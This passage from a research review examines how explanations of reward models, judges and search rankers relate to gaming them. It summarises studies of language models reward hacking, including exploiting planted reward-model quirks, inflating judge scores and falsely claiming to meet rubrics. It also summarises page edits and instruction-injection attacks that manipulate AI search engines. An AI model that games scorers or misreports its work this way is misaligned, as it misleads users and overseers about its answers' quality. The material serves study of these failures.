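|---|---|
| A random candidate | Whether selection helps at all |
| Best-of-16 by score | Whether the explanation improves on the score |
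| Best-of-n with as much computation as the explanations used | Whether the explanation is worth its cost |
| The same formula with weights taken from a different answer | Whether the explanation's content matters |
| A fixed rule without an explanation, such as a length limit | Whether a simpler safeguard does as well |

Matching computation matters because LIME with 1,000 altered copies would need 16,000 extra scorer calls for each prompt. Generating a candidate usually takes more computation than scoring one, so the matched $n$ would have to be based on measured computation.

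People would compare the chosen answers in pairs without knowing which method had picked them, and questions with known answers would also be checked for correctness. People would not need to judge prompts where both methods pick the same answer. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% against 45%, the experiment would need about 780 prompts on which the methods disagree. If they disagree on 40% of prompts, it would need nearly 2,000 prompts in total.

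The experiment should be repeated with 4, 64 and perhaps 256 candidates, because a method that discounts a scorer's quirks has little to correct when there are few candidates to choose from. It should also cover several scorers, including one with a known quirk and one that developers have already corrected. For the training version, the judge should compare models at the same score as well as after the same number of training steps. If the model trained with explanations gave better answers at the same score, the explanations would have changed what it learned. If the answers were equally good, the explanations would only have sped up training.

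## Experiments in which the scorer's preferences are known and exploited

A writer who cares only about the score can use an explanation of the scorer as a list of features to add. Researchers have deliberately created this situation, either by telling a language model what scorers like or by training it against a scorer whose preferences they had planted. Because they know the preferences in advance, they can count how often the preferred features appear in the outputs.

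### Quirks that a model had only read about

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 quirks of reward models and taught a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, about them. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate and Python code with camelCase variable names, and penalise health answers that suggest seeing a doctor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents set in a fictional world where an Oxford study had discovered the quirks. Its instructions for the documents stressed that users do not share these preferences. After training on the documents, Haiku assigned an average probability of 90% to the correct answers on multiple-choice questions about their contents, up from 42%.

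The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the quirks and held out the other five. They sampled answers with a prompt that told the model to maximise its reward model score and to plan in a private scratchpad. They deleted the prompt and the scratchpad, removed every example where a held-out quirk could have applied, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining questions and answers. One held-out quirk was a preference for colour words in Spanish answers, so they removed all Spanish answers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for each of the 47 quirks that an answer exploited.

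The table shows how often answers exploited a held-out quirk when it could have applied.

| | Before exploitation training | After exploitation training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 17% | 20% |
| With the documents | 20% | 45% |

The starting rate is above zero because ordinary answers sometimes contain a rewarded feature. The documents and the exploitation training each added about three points alone, but together they added 28. After being rewarded for exploiting some quirks, the model began to exploit others that it had only read about. The rate for the 47 trained quirks rose less, from 23% to 37%.

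The 20% in the lower-left cell probably understates the effect of reading the documents. Marks and colleagues put a special tag before every document during training, which made the knowledge less likely to surface in ordinary answers. Without the tag, models exploited the quirks more often after training on the documents alone. The model without documents learned the trained quirks less well, so the documents may have made the later training more effective as well as supplying knowledge.

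A manual review also found a few fine-tuning examples that exploited held-out quirks despite the filter. The researchers therefore ran a version with the documents and reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning, and exploitation of the held-out quirks still rose.

They also tested quirks that the model first met in its prompt, which is closer to the position of an editor who reads an explanation just before writing. The prompt contained several news articles and a question about one of them. A different article reported a new preference of reward models, such as a liking for the word "riveting". Control prompts attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or second-language learners. The model initially followed preferences attributed to reward models no more than those attributed to the other groups, but it came to follow them more during exploitation training.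 A smaller difference, on average, also appeared in models that had never seen the documents.

Nobody judged the quality of the answers. The quirks are undesirable by design, and the reward came from a language model that counted them. Marks and colleagues left real reward models out of the reward because those models gave lower scores to answers that exploited the quirks. The documents were therefore an unfaithful explanation of real scorers, and a writer who followed them would have produced worse answers and received lower scores.

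### What the open replication reproduced

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used the same documents, without the tag, and replaced both later stages with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For each question, they sampled several answers, counted the quirks in each, and paired the answers that had the most quirks with those that had the fewest.

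They then wrote 100 test questions per quirk, choosing ones where exploiting the quirk would be plainly inappropriate. For the chocolate quirk, a suitable question is a request for a hummus recipe. DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and held-out quirks, so the main finding also held for a second model and a different training method.

Fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone did not reproduce this result. The resulting model exploited the trained quirks more often than the model that had only read the documents, but it exploited the held-out quirks less often. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect this happened because their filter missed answers where a held-out quirk could have applied but did not. Fine-tuning on those answers would teach the model to leave the quirk out. DPO would be less affected, because it learns from the difference between two answers and the quirk would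 usually be missing from both.

The test that introduced quirks in the prompt reproduced only weakly. Exploitation of reward models' preferences rose slightly more than that of other groups' preferences, but the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For Haiku, the gap had grown by 11 percentage points. The evidence that a model will act on a list of quirks is therefore stronger when the list was part of its training than when the model reads it in the prompt.

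### Planted preferences for formatting

In both of those studies the model had a description of the scorer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave their models only scores from reward models with a planted preference for either bold text or lists. To plant the preference, they started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed all responses containing that format. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response used the format and the rejected one was the same response without it. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs that differed only in that format, where an unbiased model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

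| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to give the scorer a clear preference for lists. The 57.5% result for bold with no planted pairs is weaker evidence of a leftover preference, because a test of 200 pairs has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

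Zhang and colleagues used these reward models to train Llama-3-8B with DPO, pairing the best- and worst-scoring of five answers to each prompt. Training increased the use of bold and lists, and reward models trained with more planted bold pairs led to more bold in the answers. Even the reward model trained without planted pairs increased both formats, perhaps because the answers it scored higher for their content also tended to have more formatting.

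In a further experiment, repeated DPO and PPO, which both kept generating and scoring new answers during training, amplified the formats more than a single round of DPO with the same number of scorer queries. After one iteration on 20,000 pairs, the model trained with repeated DPO already used the formats about as much as a model trained once on 60,000 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-n also exploits these preferences. As a rough upper limit, if 30% of candidates contain a list and the scorer always prefers a list, the winner has a list 76% of the time with four candidates and 99.7% of the time with 16. A real scorer also weighs content, so its winners would contain lists less often.

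The experiment counts formatted answers but does not measure whether readers were worse off. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people often like lists, so some of the extra lists may have been improvements. Emoji and links would test for gaming more clearly, because GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with them about 87% of the time, whereas the human votes Zhang and colleagues examined showed no comparable preference.

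### A judge that explains its marks

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to both judge and revise 23 college application essays written by people. The model scored each essay from 1 to 10 under a rubric covering conventions, depth, details and style, and explained the scores in written feedback. It then rewrote the essay using the scores and feedback, and the cycle ran five times.

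For comparison, Pan and colleagues recruited 23 people with humanities backgrounds to rate the essays using the same rubric. Three people rated each essay, and nobody rated more than one essay from the same sequence of edits. A second, "offline" copy of the language model also scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the final round. The offline copy's scores stayed close to the human ratings. People agreed with the judge's rising scores only on conventions (grammar and punctuation). On the other criteria, their ratings stopped improving after one edit or fell in the last few rounds.

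One of the essays that Pan and colleagues print shows how this can happen. The writer tells of founding a school choral speaking team and failing to get its members to rehearse. GPT-3.5 gave these scores as judge:

| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First edit | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Second edit | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
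| Third edit | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The judge's first feedback listed several faults, including a lack of depth and vivid sensory description. The author's first edit added no new events and replaced "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with a less vivid reference to overwhelming disappointment, yet the score for details rose from 5 to 8. The judge's next feedback again called for deeper reflection. The author added two sentences about trust and collaboration after the essay's closing joke, repeating a lesson already in the essay, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third edit left the text unchanged, but the judge lowered the scores for depth and details, so some of the score changes are noise.

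Three conditions affected the size of the gap between the judge and people:

- **Shared history.** The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when one saw one round and the other saw three.
- **Longer history.** When both saw three earlier rounds, the gap was larger than when both saw one.
- **The model.** GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but less, and human ratings rose in the later rounds.

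Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the offline copy is also the same model and mostly agreed with people. A judge that sees its own advice may reward the author for following it, but if so, a judge that saw three rounds should also have overrated an author that saw one. Each condition had only 23 essays, so the study could have missed a real gap in the mixed conditions.

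Some of the decline may also come from repeated rewriting. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) had a language model refine its own answers without a judge. The answers grew longer, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Answers improved steadily when a judge decided at each step whether to keep the revision, so a scorer can help by rejecting bad edits. A fair test of written feedback would also compare the result with best-of-n. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) requires refinement to beat the answer the same judge picks from an equal number of fresh answers. Pan and colleagues did not make this comparison.

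### Later experiments without written feedback

Judges can be fooled even when they give no reasons. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer GSM8K maths problems and judge their own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained them on the judgements with DPO. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control that used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy hardly changed.

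Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by suppressing step-by-step reasoning. When the models could reason, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was 9 to 13 points. If accuracy is $a$, the judge accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $m$ of correct ones, the gap is

$$(1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

A model that is usually right therefore leaves little room for this kind of gaming.

The accepted wrong answers became shorter during training, so the model had not learned to pad. Other judges also accepted more wrong answers, with a Llama judge's rate rising from 48% to 57% and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Asking the judge to recompute the answer helped little, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted only 1.2%. As in the essay experiment, the judge was more reliable when its verdict depended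 less on the author.

Training on rubrics, which are checklists that a language model marks, has produced similar results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised the rubric score, but judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of pairs and another in nearly all. One trained answer to a question about a baby with a fever was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both criteria that came from physicians. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a trained model increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. Late in training, all eight of its answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts.

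### Separating the explanation from the goal

An explanation that names a quirk and an instruction to maximise the score are different causes, and few experiments vary only one of them.

| Comparison | What varies | What stays fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, with and without documents | Knowledge of the quirks | Exploitation training | 45% against 20% on held-out quirks |
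| Marks and colleagues, before and after exploitation training | Reward for exploiting quirks | Knowledge of the quirks | 20% to 45% on held-out quirks |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, with and without a prompt to maximise the score | The instruction, plus a reminder of the quirks | The model | More exploitation with the prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues, with and without planted pairs | The scorer's quirk | Training method, no explanation | More of the planted format |
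| Zhou, judge's verdict or correct answer as reward | The scorer | Training method, no explanation | The judge's acceptance outruns accuracy only when it sets the reward |

The third comparison comes closest to testing an instruction alone. Sheshadri and colleagues sampled some answers with a prompt to maximise the reward model's score and others without it, and the prompted answers exploited more quirks. But they also wrote the opening words of the prompted answers, which set out a plan to exploit the quirks from the Oxford study. The difference could come from the prompt, the prewritten plan, or both. In the essay experiment, the author always received the rubric, scores and feedback together, so that experiment cannot separate their effects either.

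The last two comparisons show that a model can game a scorer without an explanation. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, knowing the quirks mattered mainly after training had rewarded exploiting them, although the versions without the tag suggest that reading about the quirks alone has some effect.

We can infer little from these results about how an ordinary editor would use an explanation, because the documents listed only quirks, none of which would have made an answer better. An attribution for a real scorer would probably mix quirks with useful features, such as correctness. An editor writing for a reader could also use a list of quirks to decide what to leave out, but neither study trained or prompted a model to do that.

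*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses the School of Reward Hacks tasks, which are somewhat closer to ordinary editing. Each prompt states the exploitable metric that will determine the grade. A judge records whether the model exploited the metric, how good the answer is, and whether the model's reasoning considered the exploit and rejected it. Running the same tasks with and without the stated metric would isolate the effect of knowing it. Comparing prompts that ask the model to please the reader with prompts that ask it to maximise the grade would isolate the effect of the goal.

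The amount of optimization against the scorer matters too. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the author received five rounds of feedback, but human ratings on most criteria stopped rising after the first. An editor who stopped after one round would have got most of the benefit and avoided the later decline.

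## Evidence from competing writers and deployed rankers

Site owners rarely see a search engine's scores, let alone a list of its quirks. They see which pages rank highest, guess why, edit their own pages, and wait for the next ranking while competitors do the same. Researchers have recreated this situation in ranking competitions and in small search engines built on language models, and a few have studied it in the field.

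### Ranking competitions

In a ranking competition, several authors each write a short document for the same query. After each round, they see the ranking and one another's documents, but not the ranking function, and then revise their own. In *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2020) entered a bot in competitions against students, who earned course bonuses for ranking well.

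The bot replaces one sentence of its document with a sentence from a document ranked above it. It learned which swaps to make from 3,399 possible swaps in an earlier competition. Each swap had a label $r$, from 0 to 4, for the number of places it gained, and a label $c$, also from 0 to 4, for how well it escaped notice when crowd workers tried to spot it. The bot learned to favour swaps with a high harmonic mean:

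$$l = \frac{2rc}{r+c}$$

A swap that moved a document from fifth place to first was worth nothing if every worker spotted it. The trained bot is a surrogate for the ranker in a narrow sense, because it predicts how the ranking will change after one kind of edit.

Goren and colleagues first tested the bot on a past competition. It revised 113 student documents that had ranked second to fifth, and the researchers ranked each revision against the other students' next-round documents. They also trained versions of the bot on only one of the two labels each. Crowd workers judged quality and relevance.

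| Revision by | Average rank (1 is best) | High quality | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 3.33 | 99.1% | 79.6% |
| Nobody (unchanged) | 3.25 | 100% | 82.3% |
| Bot trained on escaping notice | 3.13 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Bot trained on rank | 2.58 | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Bot trained on both | 2.67 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

If the workers' judgements of relevance measure true quality, the bot improved the documents. The source of the sentences probably mattered more than the training target, because the bot that ignored rank also took its sentences from higher-ranked documents and made nearly every document relevant. Training on rank alone lowered quality very little, since the gap between 97.3% and 98.2% is a single document. But the borrowed sentence already appears elsewhere in the results, so someone who reads the whole list learns nothing new from it. Goren and colleagues used copying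 only to test the idea and note that a real author would face copyright problems.

In live competitions on 15 queries, the bot's average rank improved from 3.13 to 2.67 in one round, while the students' worsened from 3.20 to 3.40. One of the bot's 15 documents lost its high-quality rating. When the bot kept revising, quality fell in every round, partly because nothing stopped it from using the same sentence twice. The essays in Pan and colleagues' experiment also got worse with repeated editing.

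### Language models as competitors

Later bots rewrite the whole document. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a document, a query and examples of past rankings, and asked it to improve the document's rank while staying close to the original. The prompt contained no explanation of the ranker, so the model had to infer the ranker's preferences. Of 192 prompt configurations, the best showed either pairs of documents with the higher-ranked one marked or whole ranked lists. Prompts that showed only past winners did worst, so seeing losers as well evidently helps a model infer what a ranker prefers.

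The two best bots then competed against students who did not know that they faced bots. About 80% of each bot's documents were relevant, compared with 64% and 66% of the students' documents in the same competitions. On quality, the bot that saw pairs did worse than the students, with 82% of its documents acceptable against their 93%, but the bot that saw ranked lists did better, with 91% against 73%. A document counted as acceptable if most judges considered it valid rather than keyword-stuffed or useless. This is a low standard, which a document can meet without being better than the draft.

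*RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) optimised language models directly on the ranker's rankings, using DPO with the highest-ranked version of a document as the preferred answer and the lowest-ranked version as the rejected one. In one version of the training, the model rewrote a document five times and the ranker ordered the results. In the other, five copies of the model competed for 30 rounds on each training query, and the preference pairs came from those contests.

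The trained models competed on 50 new queries against four untrained rivals built on other language models. After training on contests, the Mistral model ranked first in 60% of rounds, compared with 11% for its best rival. After training on isolated rewrites, it ranked first in only 29%, compared with 20% for its best rival. Training on the ranker's preferences alone therefore gave a smaller advantage than also practising against authors who adapt. However, a Llama model trained on contests won no more often than its best rival.

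The trained model's advantage also depended on the ranker. A Mistral model trained against the ranker Contriever won 50% of rounds under another neural ranker, E5, and 58% under BM25. Training against E5 transferred less well, winning 27% to 29% of rounds under other rankers. Testing a writer under a different ranker is an easy way to check whether it has learned its training ranker's quirks or something closer to relevance.

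In the first round, the trained model's documents were significantly more relevant than its rivals', even though it was trained using only the ranker's ordering. By round 30, the advantage had shrunk because the rivals had moved towards similar, highly relevant documents. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) found in *Competitive Retrieval* that people competing for several queries at once also copied past winners. Their theoretical analysis suggests that this competition may never stabilise, so top results would keep changing for reasons unrelated to editorial judgement.

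### Rules learned from a generative search engine

A generative search engine retrieves pages and has a language model write an answer that cites them. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of editing a page to gain more space in such answers. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, built a system called AutoGEO that learns an engine's preferences as written rules, in five steps:

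1. For each query, the engine writes an answer from five retrieved pages. AutoGEO measures each page's visibility, which is its share of the answer's text, with more weight on earlier passages.
2. A language model compares the two pages with the largest difference in visibility and explains the difference.
3. The model condenses the explanation into short insights.
4. It merges the insights from thousands of queries, in stages, into candidate rules.
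5. It removes rules that are ambiguous or seem spurious.

One resulting rule is to cover all the key aspects of a topic, and another is to explain causes and mechanisms. For shopping queries, the rules favour step-by-step instructions and clear recommendations. AutoGEO then prompts a language model to rewrite a page using the rules. The prompt presents them as "Quality Guidelines", although they describe what the engine cites, not what readers value.

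Wu, Zhong and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do the rewriting at less than 1% of the cost. The training reward combined the page's visibility, the share of rules the rewrite followed, and how well the rewrite kept the original's key points.

Across three sets of queries, with an engine built on Gemini, the large model's rewrites gained on average 51% more visibility than the best of nine hand-written strategies, and the small model's gained 21% more. To check that the engine's answers did not get worse, the researchers measured the answers' clarity, insight and coverage of key points from a reference answer. They ran the same checks on two attacks that insert instructions to the engine into a page. The table shows results for research questions.

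| Rewriting method | Visibility | Key points covered | Clarity | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.18 | 40.33 | 60.10 | 51.07 |
| Hijack attack | 31.20 | 39.00 | 59.08 | 49.52 |
| Poisoning attack | 30.71 | 38.14 | 57.82 | 48.80 |
| AutoGEO, large model | 43.76 | 42.40 | 61.97 | 53.79 |
| AutoGEO, small model | 38.53 | 40.33 | 61.48 | 52.67 |

The attacks raised visibility and made the answers slightly worse on these three measures. AutoGEO raised visibility further while the answers stayed the same or improved a little. But the differences in answer quality are only one to three points, and the table has no error bars.

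Results were less reassuring for an engine built on Claude. The precision of its answers, a measure of how faithful they are to their sources, fell from 83.45 to 78.78 on a general set of queries with the large model's rewrites. On research questions, it reportedly fell from 96.51 to 84.98, but 96.51 is also the figure given for recall and may be a copying error.

A stable answer is also weak evidence that the page is still accurate. The engine draws on five pages and only one has changed, so that page could become less accurate without much effect on the answer. The five pages' shares also add up to 100%. If one page's share rises from 20% to 44%, the average share of the other four must fall from 20% to 14%, even if they are just as useful as before.

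An ablation of the small model's training is one of the few comparisons between an explanation and the raw score as training signals. Visibility reached 38.53 with all three rewards, 34.38 without the visibility reward, and 31.41 without the reward for following rules. The rule reward, which represents the explanation, therefore helped raise visibility more than the visibility reward did, perhaps because a count of satisfied rules gives the model steadier feedback. The comparison is incomplete because the model trained without the rule reward still saw the rules in its prompt and had started by imitating rule-based rewrites. It also doesn't show which version wrote better pages.

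The rules were first drawn from correlations, and a page that is cited more may also be longer, better written and more comprehensive. A language model comparing two pages can only guess which feature mattered. Rewriting pages to follow the rules and rerunning the engine tests whether the rules as a set cause higher visibility. Wu, Zhong and colleagues also tested each rule separately and found that every one raised visibility. But a language model asked to follow one rule may polish the whole page, which could explain some of the gain. Asking only for fluent writing raised visibility from 20.18 to 27.75 on research questions.

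Liu and Xu (2026), in *Think Before Writing*, describe a system that searches over readable features of a page, such as its structure and content, with visibility and quality as separate objectives, and then has a language model write the text. They report higher visibility on three engines with no loss of quality, and find that a document's overall content influences citation more than isolated changes of wording do.

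### Surrogates built to fool a ranker

A surrogate can also help someone promote a page without improving it. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) copies a ranker much as Singh and Anand did, but to attack it rather than explain it. The method trains a surrogate on the target ranker's orderings and uses it to estimate which words matter most to a document's position. It then replaces a few of those words with near-synonyms and keeps the changes that raise the document's rank. The researchers published the attack to expose weaknesses in neural rankers before search engines deploy them.

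The test used a ranker built on BERT and 200 queries, with nine documents per query, all ranked between 11th and 100th. The attack changed 4.0% of the words on average and moved 96.7% of the documents up by at least one place. On short passages, it changed 7.8% of the words and moved 91.4% of the passages up. Stuffing the text with query words moved up 93.1% of the full documents and 99.5% of the passages, but changed about three times as many words.

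Annotators rarely noticed the attack, judging 85% of the altered documents to be untouched, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of the keyword-stuffed ones. The altered documents scored 3.23 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 3.50 for the originals. However, they averaged only 1.37 for preserving the original meaning, on a scale where 1 means partly preserved and 2 means fully preserved. Replacing words with near-synonyms adds no information, so raising a document's rank this way is gaming even when the meaning is preserved.

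The surrogate's attributions helped but were not essential. When the attack chose words at random, 86.1% of the documents still moved up. A version without the step that selects synonyms and checks each against the real ranker promoted only 39.6%. As with the search methods that matched or beat LIME, much of the effect came from querying the scorer directly.

The 96.7% figure should not be taken as typical, because it counts a rise of a single place as a success. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured a success rate of 57.4% for PRADA in its own tests, before adding a defence. With full access to a ranker, an attacker may need even fewer changes. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (Wang, Lyu and Anand, 2022) found that three well-chosen words at the start of an irrelevant passage were enough, on average, to move it from below 50th place into the top three. About half of the promoting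 words came from the query, but others, such as "tornadoes", worked for many unrelated queries, which makes them clear examples of scorer quirks.

### The edits allowed and the test of quality

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, describe optimising a page $x$ for a query $q$ as one problem, whatever the method:

$$r^* \in \underset{r(x)\,\in\, C(x)}{\arg\max}\; J(q, r(x))$$

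Here $r$ is a way of editing the page, $J$ is its expected visibility, and $C(x)$ is the set of edited versions that the evaluation rules allow. An honest editor and an attacker can optimize the same $J$, and even use the same surrogate to predict it. They differ in which edits they allow themselves and in how, if at all, they test quality, which $J$ does not measure.

| Study | Edits allowed | Test of quality |
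|---|---|---|
| Goren and colleagues | One sentence, taken from a higher-ranked document | People judge quality and relevance |
| Bardas and colleagues | A rewrite of up to 150 words, close to the original | People judge validity and relevance |
| Wu, Zhong and colleagues (AutoGEO) | A full rewrite that follows the rules | Measures of the engine's answer |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues (PRADA) | Near-synonyms for a few words | People judge grammar, meaning and whether they notice the attack |

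The size of an edit is a poor guide to its purpose, because PRADA, an adversarial attack, makes the smallest changes in the table. Whether people notice the edit is also a poor guide. Goren and colleagues used a similar test for their label $c$, and their bot would have learned from it to make inconspicuous swaps even if the new sentences had been irrelevant. The evidence that the documents improved comes from their separate relevance judgements.

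Comparisons between methods are also unreliable when some methods can edit more text than others. Wen and colleagues warn that a method allowed to rewrite a whole page may beat one that can only add a short text, even if its search algorithm is no better. AutoGEO's lead over the two attacks may partly reflect this difference. The lead shows that a cooperative rewrite can get more visibility than an attack, but not that a dishonest writer with the same freedom would get less.

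In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) proposes distinguishing optimisation from manipulation by truthfulness, preserved meaning, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions. By this standard, some familiar GEO advice is doubtful. The first GEO study found that adding statistics to a page raised its visibility, but it did not strictly require the statistics to be true.

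### When everyone edits

Most of these experiments change one page and leave its competitors alone, so they estimate what an author gains by being the only one to act. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) varied the share of competing pages that also used GEO from 0 to 80%. With every existing method, the optimised page lost visibility as that share rose. At 80%, single-strategy methods left a page less visible than an unedited page was when nobody optimised. Unedited pages lost visibility too, so an author may have to keep editing to limit the loss. The paper's own method, which considers competitors' pages when choosing a strategy, did better, but five competing pages still cannot all gain a larger share of visibility.

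The edits may still help readers despite this loss. If every page adds a missing explanation, the answers can improve even though no page gains visibility. If every page adds keywords instead, the pages get worse and again none gains visibility, so visibility alone is not enough to tell whether the edits helped readers.

### Evidence from the live web

Martinez reviewed 45 studies of generative engine optimization (GEO) published up to July 2026. Experiments that edit a page and run the engine again establish cause and effect, but usually for pages the engine has already retrieved. No technique in the review had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page or what readers do next.

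Some rewrites that attract citations make a page less likely to be retrieved. In the first GEO study, adding quotations raised a page's position-weighted share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%. Such an edit would still lower the page's expected share if it cut the chance of retrieval by more than 29%.

Site owners also have trouble testing their own edits because engines vary from one run to the next. In one study that Martinez describes, covering four engines over 45 days, the overlap between the sources cited on different days was about 0.34 to 0.42, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Repeated queries within 24 hours varied about as much. A citation the day after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit helped. Repeating each query many times, with an unedited page as a control, would be a fairer test.

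Without experiments, researchers can only observe how pages change. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) ranked successive versions of pages from a large web collection and found that pages that lost for a query became more similar to earlier winners, as they do in competitions. The paper has no direct evidence that the pages' writers wanted to rank for those queries. They may have been copying one another for other reasons or following the same news.

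The best-known study of search quality, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), is also observational. It monitored Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year using 7,392 product-review queries. Most of the reviews in the search results used affiliate marketing, in which the publisher earns a commission when readers buy through its links, although only a small share of product reviews on the web do. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised and to show signs of lower text quality.

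This pattern is consistent with rankers rewarding optimisation and writers exploiting it. But sites with money to spend on optimisation may also rank well for other reasons, such as their reputation or the number of links to them. The researchers did not edit pages, so they could not separate these explanations. Simple text can also suit a reader who only wants to know which kettle to buy, so measures of text quality may not match what readers value.

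*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya on scoring rules rather than writing. The rules were like those of digital lenders, which judge people by how they use their phones. An app recorded participants' phone use and paid them according to such rules. The researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to change and built rules that accounted for this difficulty. When people knew the rules and could respond to them, the adjusted rules predicted better than ones from standard machine learning.

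The experiment is strong evidence that a scorer can remain useful after disclosure, but it measured how well the scorer predicted, not whether what it predicted improved. Phone habits can indicate income without causing it, so making extra calls to satisfy a rule would normally be gaming. For text, the same approach would mean giving less weight to features that are easy to fake. A ranker might give less weight to repeated query words than to an original measurement, if it could distinguish real measurements from invented ones.

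## Using explanations to correct the scorer or check the winner

The owner of a scorer can use an explanation to remove its quirks, while a writer can only respond to them. RewardExplainer did this by using its mechanisms to guide further training. Two other methods need no retraining because they find the part of the scorer's computation that carries an unwanted feature and switch it off. Someone who can't change the scorer can still test its winning output before accepting it.

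### Removing a direction from the scorer

Fein and colleagues, who padded the GSM8K answers, work on a reward model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which its final layer computes the score. They look for a direction among these hidden states that separates responses with a feature from responses without it. They call the correction mechanistic reward shaping. It has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12".
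2. Record the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each response.
3. Subtract one group's average hidden state from the other's and scale the difference to unit length. The result is a direction $p$, called a probe.
4. Whenever the model scores a new response, remove the part of its hidden state that lies along $p$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. The probe acts as an explanation of the scorer's internals, and step 4 also tests that explanation. If removing the direction changes how the scorer treats hedged answers, the direction carried information about hedging.

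On the maths problems, the correction narrowed the gap between short and padded correct answers, both in scorers that rewarded padding and in those that penalised it. Before the correction, adding a phrase of doubt to correct answers lowered the five scorers' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and all five preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Afterwards, each scorer favoured the direct version of an answer when it could identify the correct one and the hedged version when it could not. The five scorers also favoured particular positions in a list of options, and removing the corresponding direction significantly reduced this effect in three of them.

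The right strength of correction depends on the scorer. Fein and colleagues labeled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and measured how well the label the scorer rated highest predicted correctness. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength correction left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. The Llama model's response to confidence labels evidently contained useful information, which full correction removed along with the bias.

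General accuracy hardly changed. With all the corrections applied, the average on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgements, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The claim that this loss is acceptable relies on a test that allowed a drop of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

Two biases resisted correction, the first of which is agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each scorer could answer and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The scorers then favoured the suggested wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. No strength of correction reduced this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. A single direction apparently represents agreement with users whether they are right or wrong.

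The second is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Scores correlated with how typical a response was of a given model, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Fein and colleagues attribute this preference to several sources that are entangled with content, so deleting one direction is unlikely to remove it.

### Fixing neurons at their usual values

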